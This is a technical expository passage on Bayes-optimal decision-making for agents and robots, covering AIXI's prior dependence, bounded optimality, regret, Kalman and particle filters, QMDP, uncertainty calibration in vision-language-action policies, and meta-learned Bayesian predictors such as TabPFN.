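The complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, supports the standard without using bets. One rule *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every possible world and better in at least one. If there are finitely many possible worlds and some technical conditions hold, every rule that no other rule dominates is Bayes-optimal for some prior. Suppose the tiger game lasts one round, and an agent listens, ignores what it hears and opens the left door. Opening the left door immediately dominates this rule, because it avoids the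 loss of 1 from listening, wherever the tiger is.

But no rule dominates opening the left door immediately. If the tiger is on the right, this gives a reward of 10, and no rule can do better. The rule is Bayes-optimal for an agent that starts out certain that the tiger is on the right. Wald's theorem therefore rules out some waste but still allows reckless behaviour if the prior is suitable. In a large enough class of environments, it doesn't even rule out waste. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that if every computable environment is possible, no policy dominates any other. Whenever a second policy does better than the first in some environment, they can construct another environment that rewards the first policy forever and gives the second no reward from the point where the two first differ.

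### Whose prior counts

The standard therefore depends heavily on the prior, and even a very broad prior doesn't remove this dependence. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent for unknown environments, has a prior that covers every environment a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter note that for pure prediction, changing the language adds at most a constant to the bound on the number of errors, but they show that for an agent that acts, it can radically change the agent's behaviour.

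Leike and Hutter's main example is the *dogmatic prior*. They take any computable policy, such as "always take lift A", and define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward after the first deviation. They mix this trap with the ordinary universal prior in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small number. If ε is 0.01, the agent gives the trap a probability of about 0.99.

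As long as the agent follows the policy, the trap and the ordinary prior predict the same observations, so no evidence can change their relative probability. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, deviating has an expected value below 0.01. The agent therefore keeps following the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, and never learns whether it was wrong about deviating. In a task where the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior could keep it at one correct bit in three, although random guessing would get half of them right.

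Leike and Hutter call the languages behind these priors unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translation into some reference language leaves the same problem of choosing the reference language. The result also applies to other Bayesian learners if the designer can weight the hypotheses freely.

If no mistake is permanent, because the agent can always return to every state, and the agent looks further and further ahead, the Bayes-optimal policy eventually does as well as the best policy for the true environment. Extra exploration also helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true. But exploring enough to overcome any prior can be dangerous. Leike and Hutter describe an agent, BayesExp, that eventually overcomes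 a bad prior, but only by taking actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

A designer can base the prior for a robot in an ordinary building on accident records or tests of the floor. The prior matters most in an unfamiliar environment, where few such records exist.

### A standard that no machine can compute

AIXI is uncomputable, so no program can carry out its policy exactly. Leike and Hutter prove that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to its score, but their proof uses a table of AIXI's actions for every possible history up to some length, and nobody could compute or store such a table for a realistic problem. POMDPs with a fixed horizon are computable, but Cassandra and colleagues cite a proof that solving them is PSPACE-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The largest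 problem they tried had 23 states.

It seems unfair to call a machine irrational for failing to do what no machine can do. In the 1990s, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed *bounded optimality* as an alternative. It takes the machine and its range of environments as given and looks for the program with the highest expected utility among those the machine can run:

best program = the program p that maximises EU(p running on machine M).

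Time spent computing counts against a program because the world keeps changing while it runs. Psychologists including Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar idea, *resource rationality*, to people. Lieder and colleagues showed in 2018 that Kahneman and Tversky's finding that random numbers can influence people's estimates arises from a suitable approximation to Bayesian inference.

The tiger problem shows how Bayes-optimality and bounded optimality can differ. When listening is 85% accurate, a machine with five memory nodes can act Bayes-optimally. At 65%, waiting for a lead of five observations takes eleven nodes. If the five-node machine kept its old program, it would open a door at a belief of 0.78, where doing so is worth about −15. Bounded optimality doesn't require the machine to do what would take six more nodes, but the old program still fails that standard because the machine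 would lose less by listening forever.

Bounded optimality still needs a prior over environments, so a bad prior remains a problem. The designer also has to find the best program, which may be as hard as the original task. Anyone can excuse poor behaviour by assuming, after the fact, that a better action would have taken too much time or memory to compute, so assumptions about the machine should come from its actual speed and memory. The ideal agent with unlimited computation is still useful for measuring how much reward a machine loses through its limits, and for deciding whether better hardware would be worth the cost.

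### Regret and the worst case

Some standards do not use a prior. *Regret* is the difference between what the best action would have earned and what the agent earned, summed over all steps. A *worst-case* standard scores a policy by its result in the least favourable environment. The lift example shows how these standards can favour different policies. The worst cases in the table are taken over every possible rate for lift B, from 0 to 1.

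| Plan | Expected reward, uniform prior | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trips, always lift A | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Two trips, lift B first | 1.13 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Four trips, always lift A | 2.40 | 2.40 | 1.60 |
| Four trips, lift B first | 2.43 | 1.80 | 0.60 |

A robot that maximises its worst-case reward should never try lift B, because that lift might never come promptly. If the robot instead minimises its worst-case regret, it should try lift B even with only two trips left, because it would lose more by missing an excellent lift than by wasting one call. Under the Bayesian standard, it should try lift B with four trips left but not with two, and a different prior would change that threshold.

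The approaches also overlap. Without discounting, the Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest possible regret averaged over the prior, because the reward available to someone who knows the environment doesn't depend on the policy. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report some guarantees that limit Thompson sampling's average regret under a prior, and others that limit its expected regret for every possible value of the unknown quantities.

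A guarantee of low regret in every environment is valuable when nobody trusts the prior. But achieving low regret usually requires trying the alternatives, and in an environment with traps, one bad trial can be fatal. If a robot faces two unfamiliar doors and one leads to a staircase that would destroy it, no policy can guarantee low regret regardless of which door that is. A Bayesian agent can at least weigh the probability of a fall, though the quality of its decision depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

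### Scoring language models on exploration

Researchers have begun to test how well agents built from large language models explore, mostly by comparing them with simple algorithms. *Failing to Explore* (2026) gave models a fixed query budget for each task and scored them by the reward they found divided by the maximum available. Simple explore-then-exploit methods outperformed the models on every task at every budget, and tests on 50 instances of each task showed the same pattern. In HillSearch, where the agent looks for the highest point of a hidden function, the models often settled early on a local peak and spent most of their remaining queries near it. The detailed analysis of this behaviour used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, so it is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

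A language model can explore better inside a program that organises its exploration. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) tested this on a five-armed bandit, a problem in which the agent repeatedly chooses among five options with unknown success rates. One randomly chosen arm paid off 60% of the time and the others 40%, and the agent had 100 choices. Choosing at random would give an expected regret of 16. The program carried out Thompson sampling with language models. It described a uniform prior for each arm in words, had one model draw a plausible success rate for each arm, and had another choose the arm with the highest rate. It had lower regret than the ordinary algorithm when the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, was 1.2, but the result depended strongly on that setting. According to *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms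 Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026), the same design also explored successfully in the word game Wordle.

None of these baselines is Bayes-optimal, so the scores don't show how close the agents came to the ideal. Thompson sampling, for example, doesn't account for how many choices remain. With one trip left, it would still send the delivery robot to lift B with probability 0.4, giving an expected reward of 0.56. Choosing lift A for certain would give 0.60, and the robot would have no later trips on which to use what it learned.

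## From the ideal model to a program that runs

A robot has to update its belief and choose an action several times a second on its onboard computer. For most realistic problems, it can't do this exactly. Programmers therefore replace parts of the ideal calculation with ones that need less computation, and some of these replacements affect more than the robot's accuracy.

### Why exact answers are out of reach

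Computing an exact posterior requires P(E), a sum over every hypothesis, and the number of hypotheses soon becomes unmanageable. Fox and colleagues note that the computation needed for tracking grows exponentially with the number of state variables that depend on one another. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller, in *Reinforcement Learning Using Approximate Belief States*, describe learning from exact belief states as promising for small problems but requiring too much computation for larger ones.

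Planning is harder still, because a plan has to give an action for every sequence of observations. In the tiger game, with three actions and two possible sounds, a plan for five actions has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 decision points, so there are 3³¹ possible plans, or about 618 trillion. Good algorithms discard most of these without examining them, but Thrun and colleagues consider exact planning to take too much computation for just about any practical problem in robotics. Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (2013) point out in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* that the best policy may be infinitely large if the task has no fixed end. They search only among policies that fit in a finite-state machine of a chosen size, like the five-node machine for the tiger game.

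### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter describes the whole belief with a bell curve, so it has to store only means, variances and covariances. Suppose a robot's belief about its position along a corridor has a mean of 10 metres and a variance of 4, and a sensor whose errors have a variance of 1 gives a reading of 12. The filter first computes the *gain*, which is the fraction of the gap between the old mean and the reading that the new mean will cover:

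K = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

new mean = 10 + 0.8 × (12 − 10) = 11.6

new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8.

The result is closer to the reading than to the old mean because the sensor is more precise than the prior. If the robot then drives 3 metres and the wheels add an error variance of 0.5, the mean becomes 14.6 and the variance 1.3.

If the motion and the sensor are linear and all the errors are normally distributed, then the means, variances and covariances describe the posterior exactly. Turning makes a robot's equations nonlinear, so programmers often use the extended Kalman filter, which replaces each nonlinear function with a straight-line approximation near the current estimate. For a pose with two coordinates and a heading, the filter stores nine numbers: three means, three variances and three covariances.

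A Kalman filter represents the robot's belief about its position as a bell curve, which can have only one peak. In the corridor with identical doors at positions 2, 4 and 8, a bell curve fitted to three equal peaks would be centred at 4.7, where there is no door. Fox and colleagues report that Kalman filters track a robot accurately from a known starting point but typically can't recover its position once they lose track of it.

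The new variance also doesn't depend on the reading. If the sensor had given 30 instead of 12, the new mean would be 26 and the variance would still be 0.8, even though the gap between the prior mean and the reading is about nine times its expected size. Many programs therefore check for such readings and discard them before the update.

### Grids and particles

A grid can represent a belief of any shape, down to the size of its cells. The program divides the space of poses into cells and runs the Bayes filter on all of them. Fox and colleagues give the example of a site 30 metres by 30 metres. With cells 15 centimetres wide and headings 2 degrees apart, the grid has 200 × 200 × 180 = 7.2 million cells.

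Computers of the 1990s could not update so many cells in real time. Fox and colleagues made the updates about ten times faster by calculating in advance the expected distance to the nearest obstacle from every pose. They also fully updated only the cells whose probability was above a small threshold, and used an approximate likelihood for the rest.

Fox and colleagues' robots worked in museums, where visitors, who were not on the map, often blocked the sensors. Adding the position of a single visitor to the state would have multiplied the number of cells by 40,000, to 288 billion. Instead, they had the program discard any reading that had a probability above 0.99 of being shorter than the map predicted, because a person in the way shortens the measured distance. They also tried keeping only readings that confirmed the robot's current belief. This worked well when the belief was right but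 could fail when it was wrong, because the program then discarded the evidence against it.

A *particle filter* represents the belief as a set of particles, each of which is one possible pose. When the robot moves, the program moves every particle according to the motion model, adding a random error to each. When a reading arrives, it weights each particle by the likelihood of the reading at that pose. It then draws a new set, in which particles with high weights tend to appear several times and those with low weights tend to disappear.

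Suppose the program scatters 1,200 particles along the corridor, about 100 at each of the twelve positions. After the robot detects a door and the program draws a new set of particles, about 291 are at each door and about 36 at each stretch of wall. These proportions match the exact posterior. Because the program needs no grid, it can concentrate its computation on the more probable positions.

But a particle filter can lose a hypothesis. With twelve particles placed at random, there is a 35% chance that none of them starts at the robot's true position, and weighting can't raise the probability of a place that has no particles. Programmers often add a few random particles at each step, which amounts to assuming that someone may have just picked up the robot and moved it. Using more particles also reduces the error, but the number needed can grow very quickly as the state gains variables.

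### Searching for the most probable map

A robot in a new building has to estimate the map and its own path together. The posterior covers every combination of map and path, and there are far too many to store in a grid. Many programs therefore look only for the most probable combination. They write the problem as a *factor graph*, a network in which some nodes stand for unknown quantities, such as poses and landmarks, and others, called factors, stand for the measurements that connect them. The posterior is proportional to the product of all the factors. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum, and if the errors are bell-shaped, each term is a squared error divided by its variance.

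The corridor example has one unknown and two factors, so the program looks for the position x that minimises

(x − 10)² / 4 + (x − 12)² / 1.

The minimum is at 11.6, the same estimate as the Kalman filter's, and the curvature there gives the same variance of 0.8. The graph's advantage is that it can still revise old poses. Suppose the wheels measure 10 metres on the way down a corridor and 9 metres on the way back, with equal variances, and the robot then recognises its starting point. The best estimate of the corridor's length becomes 9.5 metres, even though the robot has already left the far end.

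The search returns one map and at most a bell curve around it to represent uncertainty. If the robot has mistaken one corridor for another that looks the same, the program may distort the whole map to fit the mistake and report small variances for the distorted map. The search may also stop at a map that is better than all similar maps but worse than a very different one.

### Learning how the world responds

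The same problem arises when a robot doesn't know what its actions do. A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions, and it gives both a prediction and a variance for any input. The variance is small near the data and grows with distance from them. The *length scale* is the distance over which the function usually changes noticeably. With a prior variance of 1, a common similarity function and one noise-free data point, the variance is 0.22 at half a length scale from the point, 0.63 at one and 0.98 at two.

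In 2011, Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen introduced PILCO, a learning program that fitted a Gaussian process to the recorded effects of a robot's actions. PILCO used this model to predict the range of outcomes for a policy, and adjusted the policy to lower the expected cost. It then tried the new policy, added the data and repeated the process. A real cart learned to swing up a pole and balance it after less than 20 seconds of interaction. To simplify the calculation, PILCO approximated each predicted distribution with a bell curve. It also chose each policy as if no more data would arrive, so it did not account for the value of the information a trial might provide.

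*Posterior sampling* extends Thompson sampling to whole environments, so each draw is a complete model of the environment. The program never has to plan over hyper-states, because it plans for a single ordinary environment each time. In the two-lift example, the robot's probability of trying lift B starts at 0.4, rises to 0.64 if lift B comes promptly and falls to 0.16 if it doesn't. The robot may therefore still try lift B after a delay and learn more about it.

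If the robot makes only four trips and draws a new rate for each, it would average 2.33 prompt arrivals, fewer than the 2.40 from always taking lift A. Posterior sampling makes more sense when the robot will use the lifts hundreds of times.

### Planning from the current belief

A program can also save work by planning only for the robot's current belief. A tree search over beliefs branches on each action and each possible observation, uses the Bayes filter to compute the belief at each branch, and estimates the value of the beliefs where the search stops. After the robot has acted, the program starts a new search from the updated belief. The search includes the value of gathering information if the benefit comes within the search depth, but the tree quickly becomes too large. With four actions and 100 possible observations, five steps lead to about 10 trillion endpoints, so programs usually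 sample branches.

Thrun and colleagues describe a related method, the Monte Carlo POMDP, which represents the belief with particles and learns the value of different beliefs from simulated runs. They applied it to a robot that had to find and grasp an object outside its camera's view. The robot learned to turn until it saw the object, move into position and grasp it. After 4,000 updates, which took about two hours on a cheap PC, it succeeded in about 80% of simulated runs. Most failures happened because the robot did not position itself well enough to grasp the object.

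### An approximation that never seeks information

Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced a much cheaper planning method called QMDP. It first computes V(x), the value of each state for an agent that can always see the state. It then scores each action in each state,

Q(x, u) = r(x, u) + γ × Σ P(x′ | u, x) × V(x′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states x′, and picks the action with the highest average score under the current belief:

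best action = the u that maximises Σ b(x) × Q(x, u).

QMDP uses the belief only in its last step. It accounts for the agent's uncertainty about the current state, but it assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after one action.

In the tiger game, an agent that could see the tiger would earn 10 points at every step, whatever it had done before. QMDP therefore assigns the same future value to every action and compares only the immediate rewards. Opening a door has a higher expected reward than listening only once the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, so the QMDP agent waits for that lead, exactly as the Bayes-optimal agent does.

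Now suppose both agents can also stand still, which gives a reward of 0 and no information. The Bayes-optimal agent keeps listening, because it still expects more reward that way than from standing still. The QMDP agent stands still, because listening gives −1 and it expects to see the tiger at the next step whichever it does. Its belief therefore stays at 0.5, and it stands still forever.

The QMDP agent listened in the original game because listening had the smallest expected penalty while it was unsure where the tiger was. An observer who had watched only that game could not have told it apart from an agent that listened in order to learn. Even if one sound revealed the tiger with certainty, the QMDP agent would still stand still to avoid losing a point. Using more memory would not reduce this error, as it would the error from a coarse grid or a small set of particles.

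Thrun and colleagues suggest fixing this by planning a few steps with the exact POMDP before using the QMDP values. The agent then gathers information if doing so helps within those steps. Two steps are enough for the agent that can stand still to start listening again. Listening twice loses 2 points, but there is a 74.5% chance that the two sounds agree, and opening a door is then worth 6.7 points, so the plan is worth about 3 points before discounting. The coastal planner in the museum instead added one number for the robot's overall uncertainty. Thrun and colleagues conclude that even crude methods of this kind tend to be much more robust than methods that ignore uncertainty about the state.

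### Bayesian parts in robots with learned policies

Many robots in 2025 and 2026 use a *vision-language-action* (VLA) policy, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Developers train it largely on recorded demonstrations. It has no explicit prior or likelihood for the state of the room, so explicit Bayesian inference mostly happens outside the policy.

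Localisation and sensor fusion are the most established examples. A mobile robot still has to estimate its pose by combining data from its wheels, motion sensors and cameras, and Kalman filters and factor graphs are standard tools for this. Other parts of the robot's software may depend on this estimate. *Agentic Robotics* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes MoMa-LLM, which builds a 3D map from depth images with known camera poses and gives a language model a written summary of the map. Its developers generally assumed perfect localisation when they tested the system's reasoning.

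A robot's memory of a room is often not a probability distribution. Hu and colleagues note that it can take the form of a map, a graph of objects or a memory buffer, and that these need not be probabilistic or contain everything required for the best decision. DynaMem, for example, removes parts of its 3D map when new depth images contradict them, whereas a Bayes filter would lower their probability according to the camera's reliability. Another system, Thea, updates its record of the scene when an action passes a separate check for success. Its developers report that some failed actions passed the check, which can leave the robot with a false record.

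Researchers have also added uncertainty estimates to the policies themselves. They distinguish *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data could reduce, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from variation in the data. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, start from the posterior predictive, which averages the policy's output over all possible network weights. Since nobody can compute this average for a large network, they train a small *ensemble* of policies on the same data and treat them as samples from the posterior. The epistemic part is then

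the entropy of the average prediction − the average entropy of the individual predictions.

Suppose one policy gives a probability of 1 to passing an obstacle on the left, and another gives a probability of 1 to passing it on the right. Their average prediction is 50–50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each policy alone has an entropy of zero, so the whole bit is epistemic. If both policies give each side a probability of 0.5, perhaps because the demonstrators used both sides, the epistemic part is zero.

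Römer and colleagues study policies that generate an action by starting from random noise and changing it in small steps. Their score measures how much the ensemble members disagree about these steps. It detected failures with an overall accuracy 8 percentage points higher than existing methods. When they used it to choose which new demonstrations to collect for three real-world tasks, the average success rate was 47%, compared with 39% for the same number of demonstrations chosen without it.

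An ensemble of two is a very rough approximation of a posterior over millions of weights, and it requires training and running a second policy. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ensemble with a Gaussian process attached to a single trained policy. The process compares the network's internal representation of a new scene with those of the training scenes, and its variance is high when the new scene is unlike any of them. Keller and colleagues compared how closely several scores tracked the policy's success rate in simulated household tasks.

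| Score | Rank correlation with success, sign reversed |
|---|---|
| Disagreement between two policies | 0.75 |
| Gaussian-process variance, one policy | 0.77 |
| Spread of one policy's own actions | 0.43 |
| Number of training demonstrations of the task | 0.82 |

The Gaussian process needed about one minute of computation per round of training, compared with about 44 for the two-policy method. But counting the demonstrations did at least as well as either. The scores mostly reflected which tasks the training data covered, and did little to predict which attempts at a given task would fail. Within tasks, the best of them reached 0.61 on a measure where guessing gets 0.5. Part of the reason is that 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs from the same starting position.

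When Keller and colleagues then blacked out the wrist camera or reworded the instruction, the variance rose clearly and the policy performed much worse. The variance also rose with some mild image noise that did no harm, and one version of the score did not detect a 3-centimetre error in the arm's reported position. The variance therefore measures unfamiliarity, which is related to the risk of failure but not identical to it.

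### How well the policies estimate their own success

Knowing the probability that a robot will succeed helps a person decide whether to let it continue. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether the probabilities that four VLA models assign to their chosen actions could be used to estimate this. They ran 500 simulated trials for each set of tasks and compared the average of these probabilities with the success rate. For example, if the probabilities average 0.9 over 100 trials and the robot succeeds in 70, the gap is 0.2.

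Calibration varied between models and over the course of a task. OpenVLA's calibration, which was tracked most closely over time, improved sharply until about halfway through the task, then levelled off or got worse. One reason is that a policy can be confident about its next movement after it has already ruined the task. In one trial, confidence dropped before the robot knocked over a wine bottle, so a monitor with a confidence threshold could have stopped it in time. In another, confidence fell below a similar threshold during a grasp that worked.

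Zollo and Zemel found two simple ways to reduce calibration error. The first was to average the confidence over 20 rewordings of each instruction, which treats the exact wording as an unknown that shouldn't matter. This reduced the error by up to about 40% for OpenVLA. The other models improved less, and one of them got slightly worse on some measures. The second was to correct the confidence separately for each part of a movement, such as turning the wrist or closing the gripper, because the error differed by up to a factor of two between parts. This reduced the error by almost 20% in some cases.

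Good calibration is not enough to make a number useful. A robot that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and always reports 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use the report to decide which tasks to stop. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, therefore score predictions by their squared error, which also rewards telling successes from failures. If the true probability of success given everything so far is p, the expected squared error of reporting f is

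p × (1 − f)² + (1 − p) × f² = (f − p)² + p × (1 − p),

which is lowest when f = p. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, p is also the value function of the policy, so methods for learning values can be used to calibrate confidence. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained a predictor to match its own estimate one step later, and to match the actual outcome at the end. This gave better predictions than conventional training in simulation and on data from a real robot arm.

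They also show why a policy's action probabilities can mislead without training on outcomes. Demonstrators may open and close an empty gripper at random while the arm is moving. A policy that copies them perfectly gives each option a probability of 0.5, although the choice doesn't affect the result. But after training on outcomes, sequences of action probabilities predicted success about as well as the network's internal features.

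A robot can also use calibrated uncertainty to decide what kind of help it needs. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) developed a system that chooses between acting, asking the user to clarify the instruction, and requesting help with the movement. They calibrated it on 80 pairs of scenes and instructions, half of them ambiguous, such as a request to move a cup to "a bin".

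### The case for leaving explicit inference out

A Bayes filter needs the probability of every sensor reading in every state. Engineers can measure this for a laser that returns a distance, but nobody can write it down for a camera image of a cluttered kitchen. A learned policy avoids the problem by going directly from images to actions. It may also learn to imitate Bayesian inference during training without being programmed to. Engineers can also get a reliable probability of success from recorded successes and failures, without a prior over states or a posterior over network weights. The strong performance of the simple demonstration count supports this case by showing that a more elaborate estimate may add little on a standard benchmark.

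But Keller and colleagues point out that no such count exists for a new task or scene, which is where a warning is most useful. Calibration from recorded outcomes is similarly limited because it depends on future tasks resembling the recorded ones. An explicit model is also easier to change than a trained policy. If an engineer replaces the corridor sensor with one whose error variance is 0.25 instead of 1, changing that number in the model raises the Kalman gain from 0.8 to 0.94. A policy trained on data from the old sensor has no corresponding number to change and may need new data.

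Learning from demonstrations can also reproduce the weakness of QMDP. A person who records demonstrations can often see the whole room, while the robot sees only what its cameras show. The person has little reason to look behind a box before reaching for a cup, so the recordings contain few examples of searching. A policy that copies them closely may learn to reach for visible objects but not to search for hidden ones. Once developers notice this gap, they can record demonstrations of searching or train the policy with rewards for finishing the task from the robot's own view.

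## Training a network to act like a Bayesian

Developers can also train a network to imitate Bayesian inference without programming it directly. They write a program that generates many tasks from a prior, and train a network with memory to do well on them. Ortega, Wang and colleagues set out the theory of this method, which they call memory-based meta-learning, in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019). Meta-learning means learning how to learn. Training slowly adjusts the network's weights. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network uses its memory to adapt to each new task.

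For a network that predicts sequences, one round of training has four steps:

1. The program draws a hypothesis θ from the prior, such as the bias of a coin.
2. It clears the network's memory and generates a sequence of observations from θ.
3. Before each observation, the network gives a probability to every possible value. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the value that occurred.
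4. An optimiser changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

The program repeats this many thousands of times with new hypotheses. The network never receives θ, and no line of code applies Bayes' theorem.

### Why the loss leads to the posterior predictive

Let h be the observations so far and q(x | h) the probability that the network gives to x as the next observation. Averaged over all tasks, the expected loss of this prediction is

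L = −Σ P(θ) × P(h | θ) × P(x | θ, h) × log q(x | h),

where the sum runs over every θ, h and x. Because the network's output doesn't depend on θ, the sum over θ involves only the first three factors. It comes to P(h) × P(x | h), so

L = Σ P(h) × [ −Σ P(x | h) × log q(x | h) ],

where the outer sum runs over histories and the inner one over next observations. By the laws of probability,

P(x | h) = Σ P(θ | h) × P(x | θ, h).

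This is the posterior predictive, the probability of the next observation averaged over hypotheses weighted by their posterior. For each history, the expression in square brackets equals the entropy of P(x | h), which the network can't change, plus

Σ P(x | h) × log [ P(x | h) / q(x | h) ].

This last sum is never negative, and it is zero only if q(x | h) = P(x | h) for every x. The posterior predictive therefore gives the lowest possible expected loss.

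For example, suppose the program draws each coin's bias uniformly between 0 and 1, and 7 of a coin's first 10 tosses land heads. The posterior predictive probability of heads is (7 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 8/12, or about 0.67. The same proportion appears in the training data. If the program tosses 132,000 coins eleven times each, about 12,000 will show 7 heads in the first ten tosses, and about 8,000 of those will land heads on the eleventh. If a network has to give all 12,000 coins the same probability, its loss is lowest at 8/12. Predicting the observed frequency of heads, 0.7, does slightly worse here and much worse after fewer tosses. After a single toss that lands heads, the observed frequency is 1, and predicting it gives an infinite loss if the next toss is tails, which happens a third of the time.

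Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells on 100,000 such sequences of ten tosses. An ideal program needs to remember only the numbers of heads and tails, so heads then tails should leave it in the same state as tails then heads. When the researchers plotted the network's memory states, the pattern closely resembled the grid of these counts.

### From predicting to acting

An agent that chooses actions needs a different training target. One option is to train the network to predict what an expert who knows the hidden θ would do. In the two-lift example, an expert who knew lift B's rate would choose it over lift A in 40% of buildings, so the trained network gives lift B a probability of 0.4 on the first trip. Drawing actions from these probabilities amounts to Thompson sampling. The expert never tries a lift to find out how good it is, so the network gets no examples of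 when such a trial is worthwhile.

The network also has to choose the actions itself during training. If the expert chose them, earlier actions would reveal what the expert knew, and the network would learn to treat those actions as evidence. When it later acted alone, it would treat its own first guess as evidence that lift B was good.

To approximate a Bayes-optimal policy, Ortega and colleagues train the network on rewards instead. The network estimates the total future reward of each action from what it has observed. Its actions are almost random at first, and the training program gradually shifts them towards the highest estimates. This is harder than prediction because nobody can supply the right answers in advance. With four trips left, trying lift B first gains only about 0.03 prompt arrivals, and the program would need thousands of simulated runs to detect such a small difference.

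### When the result fails to hold

The derivation describes the best possible predictor, which a real network can match only if it has enough capacity. A coin predictor that could remember only the last toss would do best by predicting heads with probability 2/3 after heads and 1/3 after tails. After 7 heads in ten tosses, it would predict 1/3 if the last toss was tails. Coins are an easy case because the predictor needs only the number of heads, which has 11 possible values after ten tosses, although there are 1,024 possible sequences. When every difference in order matters, the number of histories to distinguish grows exponentially with their length. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that in tests a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, could approximate the Bayesian prediction, but that this became harder as the inputs gained dimensions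 and the prior gained components.

Training also has to continue for long enough. The loss weights each history by its probability, so training includes few examples of rare ones. If almost all the training coins were nearly fair, ten heads in a row would occur about once in a thousand sequences, and a bad prediction afterwards would hardly affect the average loss. With enough training, a network can match the Bayesian predictions very closely. In *Universal priors* (2026), a trained transformer's estimates differed from the exact Bayesian ones by far less than the exact method's own regret. That test used simple priors whose exact answers were easy to compute.

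A network may also receive more data than it did in training. The network that Ortega and colleagues trained on ten tosses made its last prediction after nine, so a prediction after ten already depends on how well it generalises. Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, examined transformers that became more accurate when given larger data sets than those used in training. Their design ensured that random variation in their predictions would shrink to zero as the data grew, but not that systematic error would. Such a network can therefore settle on a wrong answer, whereas an exact Bayesian predictor whose prior includes the truth would converge on the right one.

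Finally, the tasks the network is used on have to come from the same prior as its training tasks. If someone gives the coin network ordinary coins from a bank, the best prediction after 7 heads in 10 flips is about 0.5, but the network still predicts 0.67. It would make the same prediction even after seeing a thousand bank coins, because its weights no longer change and its memory resets with each coin.

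### Prior-data fitted networks

In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to whole data sets. Their program draws data sets from the prior, hides some of the answers in each, and trains a transformer to predict them from the rest. They called the result a prior-data fitted network. Given a new data set, the trained network makes its predictions in a single pass.

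The method needs only a program that can generate examples from the prior, whereas standard approximations need formulas for the probabilities, which can be hard to compute. For example, Müller and colleagues defined a prior over neural networks of different shapes with a program that picks a shape at random, fills in random weights and records the outputs. They trained another network to recognise handwritten characters, first on random straight lines drawn by 55 lines of code and then on real characters.

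Müller and colleagues first tested the method on a Gaussian process with fixed settings, where the exact posterior predictive is known. The network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. When the settings were also unknown, the network came closer to the true posterior predictive than two standard methods did, and ran more than 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other. These speeds exclude training, which is slow but happens only once. On 20 small tables of real data, with 30 labelled rows at a time, the network took 13 seconds. XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, had to be tuned for each table and took almost 21 hours. The network also had a lower calibration error, at 0.025 compared with 0.066. However, the researchers had adjusted its prior using six other data sets, so the prior was partly an engineering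 choice.

The best-known network of this kind is TabPFN, which predicts one column of a table from the others. According to *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the original version was trained on tables from a mixture of random cause-and-effect models and random neural networks. That version could handle 1,000 rows and 100 columns. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), released in September, can handle a million rows and 6,000 columns. It ranks first on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 data sets. It leads AutoGluon, a system that tunes and combines many models, by 130 rating points, or about two wins in every three comparisons, and takes a fifth of the time.

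These scores show that the prior suits many real tables, but not how accurately the network computes the posterior predictive. They also show where the prior fits less well. Earlier versions were weaker at predicting for a group missing from the data, such as a new hospital. Prior Labs changed the generator to produce tables whose test rows come from a different group, and the new version narrowed the gap. The company also enlarged the network and changed how it reads each cell, so the new tables may not account for all of the improvement. Carefully tuned conventional networks still do better on very large tables, grouped data and data that change over time, although the new version matches the best methods on the last two when tables have at most 100,000 rows.

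### Teaching a language model with a Bayesian assistant

A language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text, which its developers didn't draw from any prior they had written down. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tried to correct such models after this training. Their main task has five rounds. In each, the model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and is then told which flight the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. There are 624 possible users, each with fixed preferences that are not shown to the model.

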